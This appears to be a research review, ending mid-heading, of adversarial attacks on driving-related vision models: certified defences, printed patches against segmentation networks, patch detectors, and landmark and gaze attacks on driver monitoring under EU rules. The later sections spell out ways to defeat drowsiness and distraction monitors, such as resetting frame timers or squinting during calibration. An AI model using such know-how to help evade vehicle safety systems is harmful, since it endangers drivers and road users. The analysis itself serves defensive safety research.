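Testing a model can show only that the attacks tried have failed, whereas a certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the output. In 2017, Arnab and colleagues could not use the existing exact proof methods because these worked only for certain network designs and did not scale to large segmentation networks.

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's insides. The developer adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the network on each copy and gives every pixel its most frequent label. If that label wins with a probability of at least $p$, above one half, it cannot change as long as the attacker's change to the picture is smaller than

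$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The attacker's change is measured by its Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all pixel values. The argument is that a change much shorter than the noise can shift the distribution of noisy pictures only slightly, so a label with a clear majority keeps that majority.

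If $\sigma$ is 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 64 colour levels, and a label is predicted in 75% of noisy copies, then $R$ = 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.17. This guarantee covers a change of 43 levels to one colour value, but only 0.03 levels per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 1.6 million values of a 1024-by-512 picture. Noise that changes every value by one level has a length of 4.9, about 29 times the guarantee. Even with 99.9% agreement among the copies, covering that noise would require a $\sigma$ of 1.6, which is more than the entire colour range. A printed patch changes a few thousand pixels by large amounts, so it also far exceeds such a guarantee and needs other defences.

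Within its limits, a certificate is more useful against precise attacks than an average score. It applies to each pixel separately, so if every pixel of a pedestrian has one, no permitted change can erase that person, whatever happens in the rest of the picture. However, the developer has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies, so some certificates may be wrong. If each had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a picture of this size could contain more than 500 false ones. Avoiding them takes either stricter statistics, which lower $R$, or more copies. With 100 copies per frame, processing video at 30 frames a second would take 3,000 runs of the network every second.

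For a landmark, the output is a position, so the guarantee has to limit how far it can move. The developer takes the median of the coordinates predicted on the noisy copies. After any change of length $R$ or less, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original predictions:

$$\Phi(-R/\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(R/\sigma)$$

With the same $\sigma$ of 0.25 and $R$ of 0.17, the bounds on the median are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the noisy predictions. If half of the noisy predictions for an eye corner fall between x = 118 and x = 123, the attacker cannot move the median outside that range. On a 256-by-256 picture of a face, the guarantee covers a change of a tenth of a level to every value, compared with Landmark Breaker's budget of 15. A range of five pixels might be acceptable for a chin, but it would be too wide for an eyelid because the gap between open lids may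 be only a few pixels.

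## Can a patch placed in the street attack a model the attacker has never seen?

So far, researchers have shown that a patch can attack an unseen model only in digital images, and only by lowering its overall accuracy. In March 2026, a patch digitally pasted over 1.9% of the image lowered mIoU by 7 to 15 points on four street-scene networks the attacker had never seen. In the main printed-poster test, from 2022, the researchers had the network's weights, and the errors stayed near the poster. No printed patch appears to have made a street-scene segmentation network miss a pedestrian.

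### What the attacker gives up

Unlike digital noise, a printed patch changes only the pixels it covers, and the values of those pixels depend on the printer, the light, the camera and the position of the car. The attacker usually doesn't know which network the car uses.

Distance alone removes much of a pattern. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals to hide vehicles from a drone's segmentation network. Each decal is 2 m wide and has 256 coloured cells along each side. If one pixel of the drone's picture covers 5.6 cm, the number of cells across that pixel is

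$$\rho=\frac{256\times0.056}{2.0}\approx7.2$$

The camera therefore blends about 50 cells into each pixel, and any pattern finer than the area a pixel covers disappears. A poster seen from a distant car loses detail in the same way.

The printer's limited colours mattered less than one might expect. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then restricted the optimisation to the measured colours. These gave a higher simulated success rate than a palette spread evenly over the digital colour range on three of six segmentation networks with fixed class lists. Further tests ruled out the obvious explanations, such as the number or vividness of the colours.

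### Optimising over many views

A patch computed for one picture and one position tends to fail as soon as something moves. Attackers therefore use expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the patch for its average effect over many simulated views:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[L\big(f(x\oplus\tau(\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a street picture, $\tau$ is a random change to the patch's size, position or brightness, and $\oplus$ means pasting the patch into the picture. At each step, the attacker averages the gradient over several pictures and random changes $\tau$, as for a universal perturbation, and then adjusts only the patch.

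Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, applied EOT to street scenes, adding penalties for colours that are hard to print and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Their loss excludes the pixels under the patch to focus the attack on the rest of the scene. As in SegPGD, the loss separates pixels that the network still labels correctly from those it already gets wrong. If 80% of the pixels outside the patch are still correct, they receive 80% of the weight. On ICNet, a fast network designed for live video, this attack levelled off after about 25 passes through the training images, while the attack with plain cross-entropy was still slowly improving after 200.

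### From pasted patches to billboards

Nesti and colleagues optimised their patches on 250 Cityscapes training images and tested them on the 500 validation images. They attacked three fast networks (ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet) and the slower PSPNet, using each network's own weights. The table gives the mIoU with a patch of 200 by 400 pixels, which covers 3.8% of the image.

| Network | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised over many views | Optimised for one position |
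|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78% | 67% | 50% | 45% |
| BiSeNet | 69% | 61% | 29% | 21% |
| DDRNet | 78% | 71% | 59% | 42% |
| PSPNet | 79% | 73% | 23% | 0% |

The random pattern is the fairer baseline because any object of that size hides part of the street. The patches optimised for one position did the most damage, but they lost that advantage when the view began to change.

The team then retrained the three fast networks on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and put patches on virtual billboards 3.75 m high and 7.5 m wide at three places in a town. With a random pattern on the billboard, the mIoU averaged 56.3% over the nine combinations of network and place. A patch optimised for one position had almost no effect (55.9%), but one optimised over many views lowered the average to 51.7%. A "scene-specific" patch, for which the attacker knew the exact geometry of the billboard and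 camera, lowered it to 50.7%.

A patch optimised over many views lowered scores by less than five points when placed on a billboard. Such patches, with the same number of pixels, lowered the three networks' scores by about 13 points when pasted into Cityscapes images. The comparison is rough because the scenes and the networks' training differ, but it suggests that realistic viewing conditions remove much of the effect.

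In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) added a second billboard of the same size. With scene-specific patches on both, the average mIoU was 45.6%, against 52.8% for two random patterns. Patches optimised over random views lowered the average by only one point. The attacker therefore needed both more patch area and precise knowledge of the scene.

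For the outdoor test, the researchers collected 1,000 pictures of their own city with a camera mounted on a car's dashboard. They used these to optimise a patch against ICNet, printed the patch as a 1 by 2 m poster and filmed it while driving towards it. The poster changed the labels over a considerable area, whereas a random poster did not. Parts of the scene far from the poster kept their labels, and the effect grew as the car came closer.

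These frames had no human annotations, so Rossolini and colleagues compared ICNet's output on each frame with its output after they painted the poster white. In the earlier frames, less than 15% of the pixels outside the poster had different labels. They tested one network and one poster, explaining that large rigid prints are expensive and that a suitable street corner without traffic is hard to find. Nesti and colleagues conclude that the weak effect outdoors makes the practical relevance of these attacks questionable.

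### How far the errors can spread

The poster test may understate the danger to newer networks. ICNet is a convolutional network, so each output depends mainly on the nearby part of the picture. Newer transformer networks use attention, which lets distant parts influence one another directly.

In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions* (2026), Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues added noise to a small square in the middle of Cityscapes images and compared the accuracy of 14 networks in the rest of the picture. With a square of 100 by 100 pixels, the accuracy of SegFormer, a transformer, fell from 73% to 25% at a noise budget of 16 and to 17% at 32. A convolutional DeepLabV3 network lost far less accuracy. Moving the square to a corner made little difference to the transformers.

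The measure is deliberately pessimistic. The team ran three attacks on each picture, aiming each new attack at pixels whose labels had not yet changed, and counted a pixel as lost if any attack changed its label. With larger squares of 200 by 200 pixels, the SegFormer networks lost about 60% of their accuracy to a single attack and about 95% to five attacks together. The attacker also had the weights and computed new digital noise for every picture. A printed poster would do less damage, but on a transformer the damage can extend far from the poster. The same transformers were more accurate than the convolutional networks on patches of simulated snow and sensor noise, so good performance in bad weather does not imply resistance to attack.

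### Networks the attacker has not seen

All the patches described so far use the weights of the network they attack. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such patches also work on other networks. They optimised one 200 by 200 pixel patch for each of seven networks, then tried every patch on every network by pasting it in the middle of the Cityscapes validation images. The last column of the table gives the lowest mIoU that any of the other six patches produced on each network.

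| Network | Random patch | Its own patch | Worst patch made for another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | 86.5% | 77.9% | 86.3% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2% | 73.2% | 86.1% |
| PIDNet-L | 90.0% | 79.1% | 89.8% |
| ICNet | 65.6% | 62.0% | 65.4% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.1% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.4% | 29.9% | 68.4% |
| SegFormer | 81.2% | 44.9% | 81.0% |

No patch lowered another network's mIoU by more than a quarter of a point. Patches made for one PIDNet did not affect the other two, even though the three are small, medium and large versions of one design. By contrast, universal noise did disrupt PSPNet in 2017, although it failed to make the network output the street scene the attacker chose.

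The PIDNet scores are surprisingly high for Cityscapes, where the recent Reload-Mamba reaches 83.2%. One possible reason is that the downloaded weights came from training that included the validation images. If so, the networks were tested on their own training images, which might make them look more robust than they are.

Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, made a patch of the same size transfer by optimising it on two very different networks, SegFormer and PIDNet-S. The attack starts with SegFormer alone, because transformers are easier to disrupt with a patch, and adds PIDNet-S halfway through. The two networks often pull the patch's pixels in conflicting directions, so one step that helps against SegFormer may undo progress against PIDNet-S. To reduce this conflict, the loss includes the term

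$$L_{\text{align}}=-\cos\big(g_{\text{SegFormer}},\,g_{\text{PIDNet-S}}\big)$$

where each $g$ is a gradient with respect to the patch. The term is lowest, at −1, when both gradients point the same way. The optimisation thus favours changes that harm both networks, which are more likely to harm a third.

The next table compares OmniPatch with the patch that Shekhar and colleagues had made for PIDNet-S.

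| Network | Used to make OmniPatch? | No patch | Earlier patch | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | Yes | 87.0% | 77.9% | 73.0% |
| SegFormer | Yes | 74.3% | – | 67.8% |
| PIDNet-M | No | 86.8% | 86.2% | 73.9% |
| PIDNet-L | No | 90.4% | 89.8% | 75.3% |
| BiSeNetV1 | No | 71.5% | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| BiSeNetV2 | No | 69.1% | 68.5% | 60.4% |

PIDNet-M and PIDNet-L show the largest falls, but they share their design with a network used to make the patch. The two BiSeNets are a better test of an unknown model, and they lost only seven to nine points. In the examples shown, every network's errors centre on the patch.

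The position of the patch probably explains part of the improvement. Shekhar and colleagues always pasted theirs in the centre. Aggarwal and colleagues ran SegFormer on each clean picture and put the patch where the network was uncertain, usually near a pole. In their comparison, the patch did less damage in the centre or at a random position. An attacker can't move a printed patch for each frame, so a fair physical test would have to fix its position in the street. Aggarwal and colleagues leave such a test to future work, along with changes in weather and light. They also describe the patch as visually obtrusive.

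### Hiding a pedestrian is a different task

OmniPatch is untargeted, so a seven-point drop could come mostly from mislabelled poles and road edges. To hide a distant pedestrian, a patch has to change specific labels some distance away and leave the rest unchanged.

Rossolini and colleagues tested this with pairs of digital patches that together cover 8.6% of the image. They made some pairs for a single image and others to work on any image. The table gives the attacked class's IoU before and after optimisation. The attacks that erase pedestrians or the sidewalk use the same nearest-label rule as the noise attacks of 2017.

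| Goal | Patches made for | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn road into sidewalk | One picture | 96% → 81% | 96% → 7% | 97% → 0% |
| | Any picture | 98% → 94% | 98% → 37% | 98% → 12% |
| Erase the sidewalk | One picture | 77% → 12% | 78% → 47% | 84% → 8% |
| | Any picture | 84% → 71% | 85% → 83% | 90% → 52% |
| Erase pedestrians | One picture | 48% → 19% | 56% → 30% | 65% → 26% |
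| | Any picture | 76% → 73% | 85% → 70% | 89% → 88% |

Patches made for a single image removed a good part of the pedestrians, but patches made to work on any image hardly did so on ICNet and DDRNet. A patch in the street has to work on any image because people keep moving. Rossolini and colleagues note that pedestrians differ in position and appearance from image to image. Road is an easier target because it fills much the same part of every image. The attack on pedestrians was too weak to justify printing a poster, even though the test was digital and the attacker had the model's weights. By contrast, universal noise spread over the whole image hid 92% of pedestrian pixels in 2017.

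The task is easier if the patch sits on the object itself. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Kontár and Horváth, 2022) shows a digital example in which a patch on a pedestrian removes that person from a Cityscapes segmentation. The paper also shows a printed patch that made a network label a real toy cylinder as a cube. The printed patch achieved a specific goal, but the paper shows only one such example and gives no success rate, and the network could label only three simple shapes.

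They also argue that a patch cannot produce every possible segmentation, since a network has only a limited number of distinct responses to it. Counting the possible patches is a simpler way to reach the same conclusion. In one of their examples, a 2-by-2-pixel patch changed the labels of 7,461 pixels. Four pixels with three colour values each can take $256^{12}=2^{96}$ forms, but 23 pixels with 19 classes can have $19^{23}\approx2^{98}$ combinations of labels, so the patch could not have set even 23 of those thousands of labels freely. For a 200-by-200-pixel patch, the same count gives a limit of about 226,000 pixels. This rules out complete control of the scene but not the removal of one pedestrian, who occupies far fewer pixels.

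A patch can also make a model label road as an obstacle. In *Adversarial Manhole*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) designed a patch that looks like a decorated manhole cover and tested it in CARLA against DDRNet, using the network's weights. They optimised it for positions only 1.8 to 2.6 m from the camera. The network labelled 96% of the road pixels under the patch as an obstacle, such as a wall, a person or a vehicle, while ordinary manhole covers had no effect. The wrongly labelled area was about as large as the patch, so the attack gives a visible object a false label, which is much easier than changing the label of something several metres from the patch.

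### Recent physical tests

Printed patches have done better against object detectors, which draw a box around each object. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore a patch printed on a sheet of A4 paper while a phone recorded them from inside a car approaching at about 7 km/h. The detector missed the pedestrian, but found them with more than 90% confidence when they wore a blank sheet instead. Hiding a person from a detector only requires lowering the confidence of the few boxes around them, whereas hiding them from a segmentation network would require changing the labels of nearly all their pixels.

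*SwitchPatch* covers four tasks, including segmentation, and reports physical experiments with a small unmanned ground vehicle. However, it defines specific goals, such as hiding an object or making it seem closer, only for classification, detection and depth estimation.

The newest physical test of an attack on segmentation, by Shrestha and colleagues in September 2026, found no measurable effect. They photographed printed decals meant to hide vehicles from above and estimated that the attack succeeded at most 13.3% of the time. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test was too small to show whether the decals failed or worked as rarely as predicted. The success rate is low either way, though a drone's view differs greatly from the view through a windshield.

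### Detecting a patch

To change labels beyond its own edges, a patch usually has to produce unusually large values inside the network. Rossolini and colleagues built a detector on this observation:

1. Read the network's internal values at the first layer where its parallel branches merge.
2. Keep only the largest value at each position.
3. Compare these values with their average and spread on 1,000 clean pictures.
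4. Add up the values that exceed a threshold which 99.9% of clean values stay below.
5. Report an attack if the total is above a set limit.

In a test on BiSeNet with Cityscapes images, this method separated every clean picture from every patched one. It adds little computation, whereas HyperNeuron, the older method it builds on, took 20% to 50% longer than the segmentation network alone.

The team also optimised patches to evade the detector by keeping the internal values small. These patches escaped detection but did hardly more damage than random patterns, while the detector caught the patches that did serious damage. This is encouraging, but all the patches were designed to cause general damage. A patch that changed only one pedestrian's labels might work with smaller internal values, and the experiments did not include one.

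The detector worked less well on the printed poster because printing weakens both the attack and the internal signal. It flagged two frames taken close to the poster but missed an earlier one in which several areas had wrong labels. The threshold used to catch even those two frames gives a false alarm on 1% of clean images, or about one every three seconds at 30 frames a second.

### Guarantees against patches

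Randomised smoothing guarantees protection only against changes smaller than those a printed patch makes. Certified patch defences guarantee that no patch up to a given size can change a label, whatever the patch's pattern.

The guarantee comes from hiding parts of the image. Suppose a developer makes five copies of an image, each with different areas covered, so that any patch of the permitted size is visible in at most two of them. The network segments all five, and each pixel takes the label it receives in most copies. If a pixel is labelled "person" in all five, a patch can change at most two of those labels, and the other three are still a majority.

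Covering part of a street image also hides pixels the network has to label, a problem that classifiers don't have. Demasked smoothing, from *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), therefore fills in the covered areas before segmenting the image. The survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023) calls it the first certified patch defence for segmentation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that it works with any segmentation model, so developers don't have to design a new network for it.

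The method probably protects a distant pedestrian less well than a road. If one of the masks hides the whole person, the software that fills the gap is likely to draw an empty street. The labels for that area then differ between the masked copies of the image, so the method can't certify them, even if nobody has attacked the image.

Developers must also decide in advance how large a patch to allow for, but a patch's size in the image changes as the car moves. If a poster of 1 by 2 m measures 100 by 200 pixels at a distance of 20 m, it covers about 1% of a Cityscapes image. At 10 m it covers almost 4%, and at 5 m about 15%. A guarantee against patches covering up to 1% of the image would no longer hold as the car approached, which is when the poster in the 2022 test had its strongest effect.

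Newer certified defences have mostly been for classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) handles images with several labels. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed to cover every possible patch position, but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work. For segmentation, *MRCert* (October 2026) still cites demasked smoothing.

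## What would displaced landmarks do to a driver monitoring system?

If a driver monitoring system measures eye closure from landmarks, moving each eyelid point by two pixels can make a closed eye count as open while hardly changing the detector's average error. Nobody appears to have published a test of this attack on a drowsiness system, whether a prototype or a product in a car. The closest experiment, from 2021, used noise to make a network report a chosen gaze direction. The drowsiness warning required in new EU cars would be hard to silence by moving landmarks, because it has to use signals such as steering or lane position.

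### From landmarks to a warning

Many systems measure eye closure with the eye aspect ratio (EAR), which uses six landmarks around each eye. Points $p_1$ and $p_4$ are the corners, $p_2$ and $p_3$ lie on the upper lid, and $p_6$ and $p_5$ lie below them on the lower lid:

$$\text{EAR}=\frac{\lVert p_2-p_6\rVert+\lVert p_3-p_5\rVert}{2\,\lVert p_1-p_4\rVert}$$

This is the average gap between the lids divided by the width of the eye, so it falls as the eye closes.

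*A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (Sawant, Kamble and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sounds an alarm when the eye aspect ratio (EAR) stays below about 0.25 for several frames in a row. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets each driver's threshold at 75% of their average EAR, measured at the start while they keep their eyes open for five seconds. A driver with an average EAR of 0.30 would get a threshold of 0.225.

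A related measure, PERCLOS, is the percentage of time the eyes are closed. Landmarks can also show the position of the head. Ersoy and colleagues' system warns of a drooping head when the vertical distance between the nose tip and the eyes exceeds a limit. To estimate gaze direction, some systems fit a 3D model of the eye, while others use a network that predicts it directly from an image of the face.

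### Two pixels on each eyelid

Suppose an eye is 30 pixels wide and the gap between its lids is 3 pixels. Its EAR is (3 + 3)/(2 × 30) = 0.10, which counts as closed under a threshold of 0.20. An attacker now moves the two upper points up by 2 pixels and the two lower points down by 2 pixels. The gap grows to 7 pixels and the EAR to 0.23, so the eye counts as open. Whether this is enough depends on the threshold:

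| Movement of each lid point | Gap | EAR | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.225 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 pixels | 0.10 | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| 2 pixels | 7 pixels | 0.23 | Open | Open | Closed |
| 3 pixels | 9 pixels | 0.30 | Open | Open | Open |

Doing this to both eyes moves eight landmarks by 2 pixels each, an average of 0.24 pixels over 68 points. With a normalising distance of 100 pixels, the NME rises by at most 0.0024, or 0.24 percentage points. RCFormer's ordinary error on 300W is more than ten times this increase. The two drowsiness systems above use MediaPipe Face Mesh, Google's 468-point landmark detector, for which the same movement would add only 0.03 percentage points. A test that reported only the NME would miss the reversed decision.

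Ordinary detector errors are often larger than 2 pixels, but they do not necessarily reverse the decision. If a detector places all six points 3 pixels too high, the EAR stays the same. An attacker has to move the upper and lower eyelid landmarks apart, and closely spaced landmarks were the hardest to control in the skull X-ray attack, even though that attack typically moved points to within a pixel or two of their targets. The rotated-eyes attack in *SemanticAdv* would not help, because rotating an eye without changing its shape does not change the EAR.

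Turning the head can cause a similar error without any attack. Wolter, Berrio Perez and Shan (2025), in *Blinking Beyond EAR*, point out that head rotation distorts the flat-image distances the EAR relies on. If the head turns 40 degrees, the eye's apparent width shrinks by about 23% while the gap between the lids looks the same, so an EAR of 0.17 becomes 0.22. Wolter and colleagues instead measure the angle between the lids from estimated 3D landmarks. Their measure varies less with the viewpoint, but an attacker who controls the landmarks could still change it.

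### How many frames the attacker must change

A blink also closes the eyes, so these systems don't warn after a single frame. Ersoy and colleagues average over 15 frames, or half a second at 30 frames per second. In the example, an attack that raises the EAR from 0.10 to 0.23 must succeed in 12 of the 15 frames to bring the average above 0.20. If the attacker can move the lid landmarks further apart, to an EAR of 0.40, six frames are enough. A median would protect better than an average against this larger displacement, because the attacker would need eight frames however far the landmarks moved.

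A rule that counts consecutive frames is much easier to defeat. Suppose the alarm sounds after the eye looks closed for 20 frames in a row. A single frame where the eye looks open restarts the count, so changing one frame in every 20 keeps the alarm from sounding. Causing a false alarm is harder, because the attacker has to make the eye look closed in all 20 frames.

An attack that hides only some of a driver's eye closure still lowers PERCLOS. If the driver's eyes are closed for nine seconds in a minute and the attack hides 80% of that time, the measured value falls from 15% to 3%. Wolter and colleagues' method is harder to fool because every 60 seconds it examines the blinks of the last 90 seconds, including how quickly the lids close and reopen. An attack that kept the lid landmarks apart would remove the blinks altogether, so making a drowsy driver look alert would mean imitating normal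 blinks over about 2,700 frames.

Commercial systems probably smooth their output too. According to *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025), a deployed system needs stable alerts rather than noisy labels for each frame.

### Choosing where the driver seems to look

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, attacked four networks that estimate gaze from pictures of the eyes or face. They chose four false directions, each 45 degrees up or down and 45 degrees left or right, and used repeated small gradient steps to move the network's estimate toward one of them. The table gives the average angle between the estimated gaze and the false direction after the attack, for pictures of one person or one group of people.

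| Network | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Face | 1.3° | 0.9° | 0.6° |
| RT-GENE | 14.6° | 3.5° | 1.3° |
| Gaze-Net | 49.2° | 26.9° | 1.6° |

With faint noise, the attacker could control Full-Face's gaze estimate almost exactly, but Gaze-Net required noise of up to a quarter of the colour range (a budget of 64). At that budget, the estimates of the fourth network, CA-Net, were still about 37 degrees away from the false directions. Xu and colleagues conclude that CA-Net is robust, but its estimates for each false direction clustered closely together, far from that direction. The attack may therefore have moved the estimated gaze a long way before reaching some limit, and a wrong estimate can matter even when it isn't the one the attacker wanted.

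Noise could mislead Full-Face without covering the eyes. At a budget of 32, noise confined to the face outside the eyes, nose and mouth brought its estimate within 1.0 degree of the false direction, compared with 0.3 degrees for noise on the eyes alone.

Xu and colleagues also tried a round patch, placed away from the landmarks so that a face detector would still find the face. It left an average error of 10 degrees. Making the pattern smoother raised the error to 18 or 38 degrees. They computed the patch from a tenth of one person's pictures and tested it on all of them. This gives little evidence about other faces, but a driver who wants to fool one camera needs a patch only for their own face. The test was digital, and they warn that printing may change the colours and weaken the effect.

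Adversarial training made it harder for an attacker to choose the estimated gaze direction, but the estimate remained far from the true gaze. At an attack budget of 16, the defence increased the distance between Full-Face's estimate and the attacker's chosen direction from 0.9 to 10.4 degrees. The estimate was still 51 degrees from the true gaze, compared with 61 degrees without the defence.

Two other papers are closely related to driver monitoring. *SecureGaze* (2025) defends against backdoors that make a gaze network report a direction chosen by the attacker. *Adversarial Robustness and Feature Impact Analysis for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2023) covers attacks on drowsiness models that use heart-rate data instead of faces.

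### Why a car is a harder target than a photograph

Many eye trackers use near-infrared cameras, which work in changing light and show the pupil clearly, as Wolter and colleagues note. The landmark attacks described earlier used ordinary photographs or X-rays. Digital noise should also work on a network that processes infrared images, if the attacker has its weights, but nobody appears to have measured how well. Printed patterns are less certain to work, because inks that differ in colour can look alike in infrared.

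Some systems judge whether the eye is open without measuring the gap between the lids. Ersoy and colleagues tested a second method, in which a small network classifies a cropped image of the eye as open or closed. It was right 99.1% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the EAR with personal thresholds. Moving the lid points by 2 pixels would hardly affect it. But the system uses landmarks to locate the crop, so scattering them could give the classifier an image of the cheek instead of the eye. An attacker could also aim the noise at the classifier itself.

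To add noise, the attacker has to alter the video between the camera and the software. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) describes a tool that injects fake images of stop signs and red lights into the video from a road-facing camera. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) includes tests that add noise to an actual vehicle's camera data while it is driving. Both papers concern road-facing cameras, but they show that someone with access to the car's network or software can alter a live feed.

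An attacker may easily get the weights for a prototype, since anyone can download MediaPipe's landmark model. A car maker's own network is probably harder to obtain, and noise made for one landmark detector barely affected others in the *Landmark Breaker* tests.

### What the EU rules require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) has set the rules for drowsiness warnings in cars, vans, trucks and buses that can exceed 70 km/h since July 2022. The system must analyse how the driver controls the vehicle, for example through steering corrections or drift within the lane. Manufacturers may add physiological measures, but the system has to work without biometric information such as facial recognition. An attack on face landmarks would not affect the required vehicle signals, though it could mislead a camera added by the manufacturer.

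Manufacturers must test the system on at least ten people, and it passes if it catches more than 40% of drowsy episodes on average, or 35% on an open road. They can instead show that it would catch more than 20% of episodes for almost all drivers. A system can therefore meet the standard while missing more than half of the episodes, even without an attack.

Distraction warnings depend more directly on the face. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), which has applied since July 2024, the system must monitor the driver's gaze. The *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) give the technical details. In normal conditions, the system must warn a driver who looks more than about 30 degrees below eye level for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. It may use cameras to watch the driver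 but not to identify them.

The timer must ignore brief errors and brief glances away from this area. Manufacturers set this tolerance, which must be at least 50 milliseconds. At 30 frames a second, one false frame lasts 33 milliseconds and must not reset the timer, but two in a row last 67 milliseconds and could reset it in a system that uses the minimum. An attacker would then need to change only two of the 105 frames in each 3.5 seconds. A longer tolerance would make the attack much harder.

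Neither regulation calls for a test against deliberate attack. Inspectors check distraction warnings with at least one cooperative driver, who looks at points such as a knee, the gear shifter and the infotainment screen. By default this driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. Both regulations do require some protection against tampering, but only for the signal that reports a system failure. (Vehicle cybersecurity has its own rules, including UN Regulation 155.)

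International rules are following the EU's. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted five new regulations in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026). They include one on drowsiness and one on distraction. The distraction regulation is based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). A Council decision published on EUR-Lex confirms that the new UN regulations will bind the EU.

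### Who would want to fool the system?

A private driver who finds the warnings annoying has little reason to compute adversarial noise, because pressing a button on each trip is easier. Under the EU rules, manufacturers may let drivers mute drowsiness warnings and must let them switch off distraction warnings, though both come back when the driver next starts the car.

Drivers have a stronger motive to defeat the system when someone else sees its results. Sawant and colleagues suggest sending the results to fleet managers and using them to set insurance premiums. A driver who muted the system or covered the camera might then have to explain why, and a distraction system must report a blocked sensor. If the driver attacked the landmarks instead, the system would still appear to work.

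Even this driver has simpler options. The driver could wear dark or reflective glasses, which Sawant and colleagues list as a major problem for their system. Ersoy and colleagues set a personal threshold during a five-second calibration, and a driver could lower it by squinting. If the 30-pixel eye in the example had a gap of only 3.8 pixels during calibration, the threshold would be 0.095, and the nearly closed eye with an EAR of 0.10 would later count as open. They did not test this, but a minimum value for the threshold would prevent it.

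A driver who relies on automated steering may want to look at a phone when the car requires them to watch the road. The monitor may decide whether the steering assistance stays on, so muting a warning might not be enough. A patch that made the estimated gaze point straight ahead would be useful to this driver even with an average error of 10 degrees, because the estimate would usually stay well above the 30-degree line. Xu and colleagues did not test shifting the gaze in that direction.

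An outsider who wants to cause a crash gains less. Hiding drowsiness does harm only if the driver is already drowsy, and false alarms mainly distract the driver. Someone who can alter the cabin camera's video may also be able to reach the road-facing cameras, where Peri and Wool's fake stop signs are a more direct way to make a car brake. Peri and Wool's defence randomly changes the width of each frame the camera sends and checks that the received image matches. The same check could expose fake video from a cabin camera, but it would not detect a patch on the driver's face.

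## Would a pedestrian missing from the segmentation make a vehicle fail to brake?

It could, but only if no other part of the vehicle detects the pedestrian in time. No published test appears to show an attack on a segmentation network causing a vehicle, real or simulated, to hit a person. The closest evidence comes from attacks on object detectors. In a 2023 simulation, a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from the detector led to collisions in 47% of runs. In the same simulator, five attacks meant to hide stop signs never made the car miss a stop, although on average they hid the sign from the detector about 45% of the time.

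### From pixels to a person in the road

The planner, the software that chooses a car's path and speed, needs each pedestrian's position and direction of movement, such as 20 m ahead and walking left. A segmentation map gives no distance and doesn't separate two people who overlap in the picture, so other software has to add this information. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes segmentation labels as an input to decisions such as avoiding pedestrians, but it doesn't establish how production cars use them. Carmakers publish little about this. Tesla has described networks that perform segmentation, object detection and depth estimation on each camera's images, without explaining which output triggers the brakes.

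If a separate object detector finds the pedestrian, the car can brake even when the segmentation map shows an empty road. Noise computed to erase people from one network's output does not necessarily hide them from another, as the failed transfer to PSPNet in 2017 suggests. The detector is a weaker safeguard if it shares its first layers with the segmentation network to save computation, because noise that disturbs those layers reaches both outputs.

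A segmentation error can also affect lidar detection. PointPainting, a 2020 method for combining cameras with lidar, gives each lidar point the class scores that a segmentation network assigned to the matching pixel. If an attack makes the network label a pedestrian as road, the lidar detector receives high road scores for the points on that person's body. The detector may still recognise the person's shape, but the lidar data that was supposed to correct the camera's error now includes it.

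### What lidar and radar can correct

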